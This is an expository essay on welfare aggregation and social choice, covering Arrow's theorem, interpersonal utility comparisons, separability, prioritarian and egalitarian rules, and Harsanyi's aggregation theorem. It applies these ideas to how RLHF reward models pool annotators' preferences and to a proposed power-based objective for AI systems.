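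Arrow left out how strongly people prefer one alternative to another because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Cardinal utilities also measure how large each of a person's gains is relative to that person's other gains, but Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds for these utilities as long as we can't compare one person with another. Ranking two worlds involves only two utilities for each person. If we may choose each person's unit and zero freely, we can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. Blackorby and Bossert use this in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004) to show that a ranking unaffected by such choices can depend only on who prefers which world, just as in Arrow's framework.

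The contradiction is easiest to see if we replace non-dictatorship with the stronger condition of anonymity, which implies that (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good. If we change Ann's utilities from u to 2u + 4 and Bob's from u to 3u + 3, these lists become (4, 6) and (6, 3), the utilities in A and B, so A and B must be equally good. If we instead use 3u + 4 for Ann and 2u + 4 for Bob, the original lists become (4, 6) and (7, 4), so A and a world C with utilities (7, 4) must also be equally good. B and C are then equally good, which violates weak Pareto because both people are better off in C.

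### What each kind of comparison permits

Sen responded by asking what becomes possible when we can compare people's utilities in some respects. We can describe the available information by listing the changes of scale that preserve it. Information invariance requires that none of these changes affect the ranking of worlds. For example, if we can compare only differences in utility, adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities preserves the information, but doubling them does not unless we also double Bob's.

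The table combines theorems from Blackorby and Bossert and from d'Aspremont and Gevers. All the theorems assume welfarism and a fixed population, and those that use separability need at least three people. Strong Pareto means a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Minimal equity means that when two people's interests conflict, the better-off person doesn't always win.

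| What we can compare between people | Changes of scale that must not matter | What remains | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | aᵢu + bᵢ (everyone has their own unit and zero) | Dictatorship | Weak Pareto, continuity |
| Differences | au + bᵢ (common unit, separate zeros) | Sum | Weak Pareto, anonymity |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Leximin | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity |
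| Levels and differences | au + b (common unit and zero) | Sum | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity |
| Ratios to a fixed zero, for each person separately | aᵢu (separate units) | Product, or Nash welfare | Strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, all utilities above zero |
| Levels, differences and ratios | au (common unit, fixed zero) | Sums of powers, such as the sum of square roots | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity |

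D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the proof for comparable differences to John Milnor. A, with utilities (4, 6), has the same total as the list (6.5, 3.5). By anonymity, we can swap the second list to (3.5, 6.5). Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 3.5 from Ann's utility and 6 from Bob's in both lists, which leaves (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). These are equally good by anonymity, so the original lists are too. Both people are worse off in B, with utilities (6, 3), than in (6.5, 3.5), so A is better than B by weak Pareto.

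A similar argument leads to the product. Multiplying a person's utilities by a constant adds a constant to their logarithms, so if everyone's unit is arbitrary, worlds have to be ranked by the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product. But d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the product still relies on one comparison between people, because everyone's zero has to have the same significance. A person's zero might be their worst possible outcome or, in a bargaining problem, what they get if there is no agreement.

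If only utility levels are comparable between people, we can replace everyone's utility by its square root. This reverses the sum's ranking of (10, 0) and (4, 4) but never changes who is worst off. If we replace separability and minimal equity with continuity, and weaken strong Pareto to weak Pareto, each remaining rule depends only on the utility of one position in society, such as the worst-off or best-off person.

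The derivation of the sum from comparable differences assumes that we can't tell whether Ann is better or worse off than Bob. We can hardly favour the worse-off person without knowing who that is, so the derivation doesn't show that inequality is unimportant. Once we can compare levels as well, weak Pareto and anonymity no longer single out the sum, and its defenders must also rely on separability and continuity. If utility also has a meaningful zero, even those conditions allow prioritarian rules. Prioritarians need that zero, since the sum of square roots ranks (9, 1) and (4, 4) equally but ranks the first higher if we add 5 to everyone's utility.

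If utility levels were comparable between persons, we could rank A and B without adding utilities. By anonymity, B is as good as (3, 6), and A gives one person more than (3, 6) does and nobody less. So anyone who accepts anonymity and strong Pareto, and thinks the original numbers are on a common scale, must prefer A.

### Robbins's scepticism

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument that we can't establish such a common scale scientifically. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he accepted that we can observe what Ann and Bob each prefer, but argued that no observation could test whether Ann's satisfaction is greater than Bob's, since neither can look into the other's mind. In a 1938 article he retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's system because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins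 had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think science could settle the disagreement. He was willing to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption.

Robbins is right that choices alone don't give people a common unit, as doubling Ann's scale shows, but something else might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to justify if well-being consists in feelings that only the person concerned can experience than if it consists in objective goods. An observer can check whether Ann and Bob are well nourished, though someone still has to decide how to weigh nourishment against other goods, such as friendship.

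Extended preferences are one way to compare utility between persons. An observer judges whether it is better to be Ann in world A, with her tastes and history, or Bob in world B, with his. If the observer ranks every such position, we can compare Ann's and Bob's levels of utility. If the observer also has preferences about gambles between positions, we can derive a common unit as well. But different observers may rank the positions differently. Harsanyi thought they would agree if the description of each position included everything that causes a person to have their preferences. John Broome objected in 1993 that a cause of a preference is not the same as its object. For example, a monk and a banker may both know exactly how their upbringings shaped them, and each may still prefer his own kind of life.

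Harsanyi also appealed to similarity. If Ann and Bob have similar nervous systems and react to a burn in the same way, the simplest hypothesis is that it hurts them about equally. We use much the same reasoning to conclude that other people have feelings at all, so a sceptic who accepts that conclusion needs a reason to reject the reasoning when it is used to compare feelings. Similarity is less helpful when people differ, for example if Ann is stoical and Bob complains about everything, which is often when we most need to compare them.

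### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Another approach, relative utilitarianism, gives everyone the same range by definition. Each person's best available world gets 1, their worst gets 0, and we rank worlds by the sum of the rescaled utilities. Doubling Ann's original utilities no longer makes a difference, because the rescaling cancels it. Suppose the only other world available gives both people 0. Then A gets 0.67 from Ann and 1 from Bob, and beats B by 1.67 to 1.5.

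But the result depends on which other worlds are available. If the third world gives Ann 5 and Bob 0, then A becomes Ann's worst world and B wins by 1.5 to 1, although A and B have not changed. The rule therefore violates independence. If A and B are the only worlds, each person gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and the method reduces to a majority vote.

Rescaling also faces an ethical objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Hausman. If one person is satisfied with cheap food and another only with caviar, rescaling treats them as equally well off when each gets their favourite, and it isn't obvious that this is fair. A related problem is that rescaling ignores how much each person has at stake. If the available worlds differ for Ann only in the colour of her curtains, and for Bob in whether he is in constant pain, the difference between her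 best and worst worlds still counts as much as the difference between his.

Relative utilitarianism nevertheless satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions, using cardinal utilities without assuming that they are comparable. The Borda count does the same with preference orderings alone. It gives an alternative one point each time a person ranks another alternative below it, and adds up the points. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who first axiomatized relative utilitarianism in 1999, concluded that social choice does not require comparisons of welfare. Most social choice theorists now agree that we can escape Arrow's theorem by giving up either independence or non-comparability.

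Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, grants that such rules refute the claim as usually understood, but argues that every acceptable rule compares people in some way. Relative utilitarianism compares Ann's gain, as a share of her whole utility range, with Bob's loss as a share of his. These shares don't depend on the units chosen, so they are comparable even when the utilities are not. The Borda count compares positions in people's rankings. Giving up independence helps in both cases because it allows gains and losses to be measured against the other alternatives. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had earlier dismissed this weaker claim as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that choosing a dictator compares only names, which the non-dictatorship condition already rules out.

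Baccelli seems right about this, but his revised claim does little to help utilitarians. If Ann and Bob both rank a world third, that is no evidence that they are equally well off in it. Adding up ranks may be a fair way to vote, but the total doesn't measure well-being.

### Many people's judgments in one reward

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a program that gives each response a number, called a reward, and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, because a single reward has to combine the judgments of annotators who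 disagree.

The program usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator chooses y over y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), where r is the reward. For instance, if y's reward is 1.1 higher than that of y′, annotators should choose y about 75% of the time. The model assumes that all annotators share one reward scale and that their disagreements are random error.

Recording and pooling annotators' choices removes any common unit for comparing their utilities. A single choice shows only which response Ann prefers. If she always chooses the one she likes more, doubling her utilities changes none of her choices. If she is less consistent when the responses are close in utility, asking her about the same pair many times would reveal how large the difference is for her, but only relative to the noise in her own choices. If Ann chooses response y 99% of the time and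 Bob chooses it 75% of the time, she may care more about the difference, or she may read more carefully. Pooling removes even these individual rates, leaving only the share of all choices that favoured y.

Suppose Ann prefers y by 4.6 units, while Bob and a third annotator, Carol, each prefer y′ by 1.07. If all three choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from their own utilities, they choose y with probabilities of 99%, 25.5% and 25.5%, which average 50%. The pooled data look the same as if all three were indifferent, even though the sum of utilities favours y by about 2.5. Halpern and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the probability of choosing a response is not a linear function of the difference in utility.

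With unlimited data, and if the model can give each response any reward, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the model predicts that a response wins less often than it does, raising its reward improves the fit. If the model predicts too many wins, lowering the reward improves the fit. At the best fit, the average predicted win rate therefore equals the average observed rate, which is the Borda score. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The reward therefore reflects how widely people accept a response, but not how much the response matters to any of them.

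As with the Borda count, how the reward ranks two responses also depends on which other responses are included. Suppose three of five annotators prefer x to y, so x wins by 3 points to 2. Now add y′, a slightly worse paraphrase of y. The three annotators rank x first, y second and y′ third, and the other two rank y first, y′ second and x third. Then y wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Language models often generate many versions of the same answer, so this is a realistic problem. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, which makes the reward stable when someone adds a near-copy, but someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

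In practice the program can't choose every reward separately, because it has to generalise to responses that nobody has judged. As a result, the learned rewards can violate even the Pareto principle. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the reward is a linear function of a response's features, there are cases in which every annotator prefers one response but the other gets the higher learned reward. This can happen because the program maximises overall fit, and misranking a unanimous pair may let it fit other comparisons better.

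### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues proved bounds on the loss in 2025. Halpern and colleagues report them for annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who follow the Bradley–Terry model. A number η measures how reliably the annotators choose what they prefer. The bounds apply to the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case consistent with the pooled choices. A ratio of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility that was possible. If the model simply maximises the pooled reward, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². When η is large, no method that uses only one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

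Strangely, the possible loss is greater when people choose more reliably, because hesitation is the only sign of how much they care and reliable choosers rarely hesitate. The bounds also assume that everyone's utility lies on the same scale from 0 to 1 and that η is the same for everyone. They therefore measure only what we lose by not seeing the utilities once we have settled how to compare them between people.

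One remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit of η/2. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. The method searches for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time, without learning a reward. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes several responses. The η/2 limit is the best possible guarantee from such data, but it is still weak when η is large.

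Asking each person for more information can improve comparisons of utility between people. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same total utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preferences and then maximise any chosen welfare function. The time people take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel, but it could equally reflect how fast they read.

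*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping each person's preferences separate until the final step. The paper assumes that everyone's utility is a linear function of known features of the outcome. How a model's choices affect everyone's welfare then depends on a single list of numbers, and a developer can maximise a weighted sum of utilities while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

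If people know that the strength of their preferences counts, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe methods that remove this incentive, such as using only the direction of each person's preference on each question, or picking one person at random and following their preferences. These methods need no common unit, but they ignore how much anyone stands to gain or lose. The weighted sum takes this into account, but it brings back the problem of Ann's scale, because doubling all her utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight. A developer therefore has to decide how much one of her units counts before calculating which model is best.

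## When world utility splits into one term per person

Once we know how much a unit of Ann's well-being counts against a unit of Bob's, we still have to decide how to combine their well-being into the value of a world. If we add up one term for each person, we can tell whether a change is an improvement by looking only at the people it affects. This property is called separability (claim 3 in the list above). The reverse also holds if there are at least three people and a few milder conditions are met, so every separable rule then ranks worlds by such a sum.

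### How a bystander can change the answer

Suppose Cara lives with Ann and Bob, and we value a world by multiplying the worst-off person's utility by 3, the middle person's by 2 and the best-off person's by 1, then adding the results. The robot can give Ann and Bob utilities of either (4, 16) or (8, 9), and nothing it does affects Cara.

| Cara's utility | Value with (4, 16) | Value with (8, 9) | Better |
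|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×0 + 2×4 + 16 = 24 | 3×0 + 2×8 + 9 = 25 | (8, 9) |
| 20 | 3×4 + 2×16 + 20 = 64 | 3×8 + 2×9 + 20 = 62 | (4, 16) |

Choosing (8, 9) over (4, 16) gives Ann 4 more and Bob 7 less. If Cara is at the bottom, Ann's weight is 2 and Bob's is 1, so Ann's gain is worth 8 and Bob's loss is worth 7, and (8, 9) is better. If Cara is at the top, their weights are 3 and 2, so the gain is worth 12 and the loss is worth 14, and (4, 16) is better.

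Economists call such rules generalised Ginis, after the Gini index of inequality. Blackorby and colleagues describe a family in which the i-th best-off person gets the weight i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. At δ = 1 the rule is the plain sum, and as δ grows it approaches the minimum. At δ = 2 the weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the rule ranks worlds by average utility times one minus the Gini index. These weights also rank (8, 9) above (4, 16) if Cara has 0, by 33 to 28, but below it if she has 20, by 87 to 88. Every rule in the family satisfies continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto, so ruling out all of them except the sum requires separability or something like it.

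### Why separability leads to a sum

The economists Marcus Fleming, Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman developed the central theorem between 1952 and 1968. Suppose a ranking of worlds with the same three or more people satisfies continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability for every group of unaffected people. Then there is a continuous, increasing function g such that x is at least as good as y exactly when

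g(u₁(x)) + … + g(uₙ(x)) ≥ g(u₁(y)) + … + g(uₙ(y)).

Without anonymity, each person may have a different function. The theorem concerns only how worlds rank, so W may be any increasing function of the sum.

With only two people, separability adds nothing to strong Pareto. If Bob is unaffected, the only question is whether Ann gains or loses, and strong Pareto already answers it in the same way whatever Bob has. The theorem then fails. Suppose we count the worse-off person's utility twice and the better-off person's once. The following pairs are equally good:

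- (0, 12) and (1, 10), so a rise from 0 to 1 is worth as much as a rise from 10 to 12.
- (5, 12) and (6, 10), so a rise from 5 to 6 is also worth as much as a rise from 10 to 12.
- (0, 7) and (1, 5), so a rise from 0 to 1 is worth as much as a rise from 5 to 7.

If g existed, a rise from 5 to 6 would add as much to the sum as a rise from 5 to 7, which is impossible because g is increasing.

A third person rules out such cases because we can use her as a measuring rod. We start Ann at 0 and find the level m₁ such that raising her to it is exactly as good as raising Cara from 0 to 1. We then find the level m₂ such that raising Ann from m₁ to m₂ is again as good as raising Cara from 0 to 1, and so on up the scale. By separability, these marks don't depend on how well off Bob is. By anonymity, they are at the same levels for Bob as for Ann. Writing ~ for "equally good", and listing Ann, Bob and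 Cara in that order, we get

(mⱼ₊₁, mₖ, 0) ~ (mⱼ, mₖ, 1) ~ (mⱼ, mₖ₊₁, 0).

So taking one step from Ann and giving one to Bob doesn't change the value of the world, wherever they are on the scale. By separability, this holds whatever Cara's utility is. Only the total number of steps matters, and g(u) is the number of steps from 0 up to u. Using shorter and shorter rods, together with continuity, defines g at the levels between the marks.

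### Straight lines and curves

The function g turns each person's well-being into their term in the sum. For the plain sum, g equals well-being, so its graph is a straight line. For the sum of square roots, g reaches 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 when well-being is 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, so the better off people are, the more extra well-being they need to raise g by 1. A concave g like this makes the rule prioritarian, and different curves give different amounts of priority to the worse off.

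| g(u) | Total for (4, 16) | Total for (8, 9) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 20 | 17 | (4, 16) |
| √u | 6 | 5.8 | (4, 16) |
| log u | 4.2 | 4.3 | (8, 9) |
| −1/u | −0.31 | −0.24 | (8, 9) |

Cara would add the same amount to both totals in each row, so her utility can't change any of these results, though the last two rules require every utility to be above zero.

The theorem also allows g(u) = u², which favours people who are already well off. To exclude such rules, many economists add the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that moving some utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the recipient doesn't end up the better off of the two. This requires g to be strictly concave. If we instead assume, as Mill did, that a benefit of a given size is equally good whoever receives it, g must be linear, but prioritarians will reject this assumption. Blackorby and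 colleagues show that the assumption and weak Pareto together imply the plain sum, even without separability.

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) named prioritarianism and compared it with the diminishing marginal utility of resources. An extra meal usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one, and a utilitarian can take this into account. A prioritarian adds that even if the benefits were equal, the rich person's would matter less.

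Parfit takes his main example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child a lot, while moving to the city would help the disabled child a little. In numbers that Parfit uses for a case of this kind, the healthy child would have 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city, and the disabled child would have 9 and 10. The suburbs are better if we add up the square roots or the logarithms of these numbers. If we add up −1/u, the city is better, but only by −0.150 to −0.151. So prioritarians can disagree about where the family should move. Parfit accepts that the view doesn't settle how much priority to give the worse off, and that we have to use our judgement.

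Parfit also assumes that a rise from 99 to 100 benefits a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Without some such assumption, the disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians disappears, because we could rename √u "utility" and the prioritarian's total would become a plain sum. Applying a curved g requires comparing differences in g(u) between people, and Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify such comparisons unless g is a straight line. They count this as an important advantage of utilitarianism, but it may only show that the sum is easier to apply.

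### The ancient Egyptians

The usual argument for separability is that some people are obviously irrelevant to what we should do now. Jeff McMahan made this argument in 1981 against average utilitarianism, which makes the value of having a child depend on how well off everyone else in history was. Parfit later made ancient Egyptians the standard example. Rank-weighted rules have the same problem even when the population is fixed. Suppose we can give Ann and Bob utilities of (8, 9) or (4, 16), the only other people are 1,000 ancient Egyptians, and the weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on, from best off to worst off. If the Egyptians were all worse off than Ann and Bob, Ann's utility counts three times as much as Bob's, and (8, 9) is better. If they were all better off, Ann's and Bob's weights are nearly equal, at 2,003 and 2,001, and (4, 16) is better.

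The robot would therefore have to learn about the lives of ancient Egyptians before serving lunch, and it may have to learn about animals too. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that at any time in recent history the Earth has had billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects. If some of these animals have well-being that counts, a non-separable rule may make a choice between two people depend on all of them.

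Blackorby and colleagues show that a welfarist who ignores the utilities of the dead must also ignore those of living people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose only that the utilities of people whose lives are over don't affect how we rank the options. Cara is alive and unaffected by the choice, but for each of our worlds we can imagine another in which she lived and died long ago with the same lifetime utility. By Pareto indifference, each imagined world is as good as the original. Her utility doesn't affect the ranking of the imagined worlds, so it can't affect the ranking of the originals either. We could ignore the dead and still count unaffected living people only if dates of birth and death mattered in themselves, which welfarism forbids.

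*Egyptians Aliens and Okies Against the Sum of Averages* describes full separability as the simplest way to avoid all such objections, but adds that some violations of it lead to more compelling objections than others. This seems right, since it would be absurd for a decision about Ann's lunch to depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, but much less absurd for it to depend on whether Ann and Bob are already far better off than Cara, who lives in the next room.

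### Inequality as a relation between people

Egalitarians can explain why Cara's utility matters to the choice even though the choice doesn't change it. For three people, the weights 3, 2 and 1 give the same value as twice the total utility minus the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. Choosing (8, 9) instead of (4, 16) always lowers the total by 3, which lowers the value by 6. If Cara has 0, it also narrows the gap from 16 to 9, which raises the value by 7, so (8, 9) is better. If she has 20, the gap narrows only from 16 to 12, which raises the value by 4, so (4, 16) is better. The choice changes her relation to the others, since Bob's loss moves him closer to her if she has 0 but further away if she has 20.

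In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin calls equality "essentially comparative". He thinks it is bad, because it is unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Prioritarians care instead about each person's absolute level, and would care just as much if nobody else were better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

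Parfit tests these views with a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. He compares an outcome where half of the people have utility 100 and the other half 200 with one where everyone has 140. The groups don't know about each other, so inequality can't cause envy or let one group dominate the other. An egalitarian can still prefer equality for its own sake. A prioritarian can also prefer equality if g curves slightly more than the logarithm, but only because the people at 100 are badly off.

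If inequality is bad even between people with no contact, it is presumably also bad that Inca peasants were worse off than we are, and the welfare of the ancient Egyptians becomes relevant again. An egalitarian could say that inequality is bad in itself only between people who interact. Parfit considers this view coherent but suspicious, because inequality also has its usual bad effects in those cases. He suggests that someone who limits the concern to a single community may really object to injustice, meaning wrongdoing by whoever produced or maintained the inequality. That objection is about how people should act, so it gives no reason to subtract anything from W.

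### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must make things better in at least one way, even if it helps nobody. Suppose half of the people in a world are blind, and a disaster blinds the rest. Everyone is now equal in sight, but most people find it hard to believe that the disaster did any good. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they see no value in a loss that benefits nobody.

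Temkin accepts the implication. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair, but he wouldn't blind anybody, since equality isn't all that matters. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderate" if they think a gain that makes nobody worse off always outweighs the inequality it creates. Moderates prefer a world with half at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100. But they can still say that having half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than having everyone at 100, even though the winners gain more than three times as much as the losers lose.

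The weights 3, 2 and 1 are moderate in this sense. If the best-off person gains one unit, twice the total rises by 2 and the gap widens by 1, so the world improves. The rule never recommends levelling down, and we can state it without mentioning inequality. Parfit (2012) replies that ranking outcomes correctly isn't enough, because we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. That matters to someone looking for the correct theory of value. But if a designer only wants a W that ranks worlds correctly, levelling down is no objection to a moderate rule, and the case against the rule has to rely on separability.

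Another reply is that equality may have value only in some circumstances. A conditional egalitarian can say that equality has no value in a world where everyone is blind, but improves many other worlds. This avoids the objection, though conditional egalitarians still need to explain when equality has value.

Temkin attacks the premise he finds behind the levelling-down objection, that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Anyone who thinks it bad for the wicked to flourish already rejects this premise. Temkin also uses an argument by Ingmar Persson to show that prioritarians can't rely on it. Suppose we can give the same benefit to a badly-off person or a well-off one. Prioritarians think the world improves more if the badly-off person gets it, even though the benefit is the same size either way. So they too think that the value of a change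 depends on something besides how much it benefits people. This weakens the contrast between prioritarianism and egalitarianism. But prioritarians can still say that every improvement is good for somebody, which an egalitarian who sees some good in levelling down has to deny.

### When value depends on the comparison

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, applies the phrase "essentially comparative" to outcomes as well as people. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good a world is depends only on what that world is like. The rank-weighted rule is compatible with this view, because the gaps between Ann, Bob and Cara are within one world. On the Essentially Comparative View, as Dancy (2005) characterises it in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, the factors that matter in comparing two alternatives may depend on which two they are.

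Suppose we compare two worlds by the most that any person would lose if we chose one instead of the other, and prefer the world with the smaller maximum loss. Let the utilities of Ann, Bob and Cara, in that order, be (1, 2, 3) in world x, (2, 3, 1) in y and (3, 1, 2) in z. If we choose y over x, Cara loses 2, but if we choose x over y, Ann and Bob lose only 1 each, so x is better than y. For the same reason, y is better than z, and z is better than x. No W can represent this cycle, because W(x) would have to be greater than itself.

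Temkin argues that views of this kind cast doubt on transitivity, the principle that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. We can keep transitivity by ranking worlds only relative to a particular set of options, but then a world no longer has one fixed value. The Essentially Comparative View therefore threatens claim 1 in the list above, while an egalitarian who uses the rank-weighted rule gives up only claim 3.

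### Adding up human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses separability in a proposed objective for AI systems, under which a robot would promote people's power instead of their well-being. For each of many goals Ann might have, the robot estimates the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. It doesn't try to find out which goals she actually has. It raises each result to a power greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, then adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. If Ann can attain any one of eight goals for certain, she has 3 bits of power.

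Heitzig and Potham assume that everyone's combined power depends only on how much power each individual has, not on who has which amount. They also assume that this total is continuous, that it rises whenever anyone gains power, and that people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they call this last assumption "independence of unconcerned agents" and credit Fleming with the result that the total must then be a sum of transformed terms, one per person.

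Three further assumptions determine the curve. Adding an infinitely powerful person changes nothing, discounting everyone's chances equally doesn't affect the ranking, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. If I stands for a person's power in bits, these assumptions give

g(I) = −2^(−ξI),

where ξ is above zero and sets how much inequality matters. Like a prioritarian's curve, g is concave, but it also has a ceiling: no amount of power can raise a person's term above 0.

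The ceiling protects people who have little power. Let ξ = 1 and suppose that Ann and Bob have 1 bit each, which means that each can choose between two goals. Each of their terms is −½, so the total is −1. If Ann loses her choice, her term falls to −1, and Bob's stays below zero however powerful he becomes, so no gain to Bob can justify her loss. But if Carol also starts with 1 bit, the total is −1.5, and taking Ann's choice away while giving Bob and Carol 3 bits each raises it to −1.25. In general, the rule protects Ann's last bit against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people who have 1 bit each. To protect her against gains to a million of them, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their assumptions may seem extreme, and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights.

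Measuring power in bits lets us compare Ann's power with Bob's, but it assumes that a bit of hers matters as much as a bit of his. The result of counting goals also depends on how finely we divide them. If the list contains forty ways to decorate a room and one way to avoid hunger, being able to decorate will look like a great deal of power. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how the robot's model divides up states. A powerful person may also be miserable, so even a perfect measure of power wouldn't measure well-being. Heitzig and Potham have so far worked out what the objective would imply in simple situations, such as whether the robot would let people pause it, and have left empirical tests to later work.

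Independence is also more controversial for power than for well-being. If Bob can block Ann's plans and the robot's model predicts that he will, this lowers Ann's power and so affects the total. But if he could block them and the model predicts that he won't, her measured power stays the same, although many people would say she is at his mercy. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't yet studied people's ability to influence one another's power.

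## Harsanyi's argument from risk to a sum

The argument from separability relies on the premise that Cara's well-being makes no difference to a choice between outcomes for Ann and Bob, which egalitarians deny. Harsanyi's 1955 premises are about risk instead, and none of them is about unaffected people. His aggregation theorem also holds with only two people.

The theorem is about prospects. A prospect is a set of possible worlds with a probability for each, such as an even chance of (10, 0) or (4, 4). There are three premises:

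1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys expected utility theory too.
3. Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

"Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Completeness means that of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other. Transitivity has the same meaning as in earlier sections. Continuity means that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and third is as good as the second. Independence means that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two is better.

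Given these premises, we can choose a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale for each person so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, whereas Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow the philosopher John Broome and write about what is good for people and good overall. The difference matters when people disagree about probabilities.

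### The proof

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with an example in which Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit. For both of them, a banana is best and a coconut worst. On von Neumann–Morgenstern scales where a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1, an apple has utility a = 0.4 for Ann and a strawberry has utility s = 0.8 for Bob. Let (apple, strawberry) be the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and let x be its overall value on a scale where (coconut, coconut) has value 0 and (banana, banana) has value 1.

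1. By ex ante Pareto, (banana, coconut) lies somewhere between the two ends of the scale. So there is a number w such that it is exactly as good as (banana, banana) with probability w and (coconut, coconut) otherwise. Let v be the corresponding number for (coconut, banana). Suppose that w is 0.6 and v is 0.4.
2. Now take (apple, coconut). For Ann, the apple is as good as a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise, while Bob gets a coconut either way. By ex ante Pareto, (apple, coconut) is therefore as good as (banana, coconut) with probability a and (coconut, coconut) otherwise. We can replace (banana, coconut) by its equivalent from step 1. This leaves (banana, banana) with probability a × w, so the value of (apple, coconut) is aw, or 0.24.
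3. By the same reasoning, the value of (coconut, strawberry) is sv, or 0.32.
4. Compare two ways of using a coin. Under one, heads gives (apple, strawberry) and tails gives (coconut, coconut). Under the other, heads gives (apple, coconut) and tails gives (coconut, strawberry). Either way Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. By ex ante Pareto, the two prospects are equally good.
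5. Under expected utility theory, each prospect is worth the average of its two outcomes. So ½x + ½ × 0 = ½aw + ½sv, and therefore x = aw + sv, or 0.56.

The numbers w and v are Ann's and Bob's weights. If we rescale Ann's utility so that a banana is worth w to her, and Bob's so that it is worth v to him, the weights disappear and x is a plain sum.

The addition across people comes from step 5. Expected utility theory adds up the values of outcomes that exclude each other, such as heads and tails. Step 4 lets us move two benefits that Ann and Bob receive together in one world into separate worlds, where the theory can add them.

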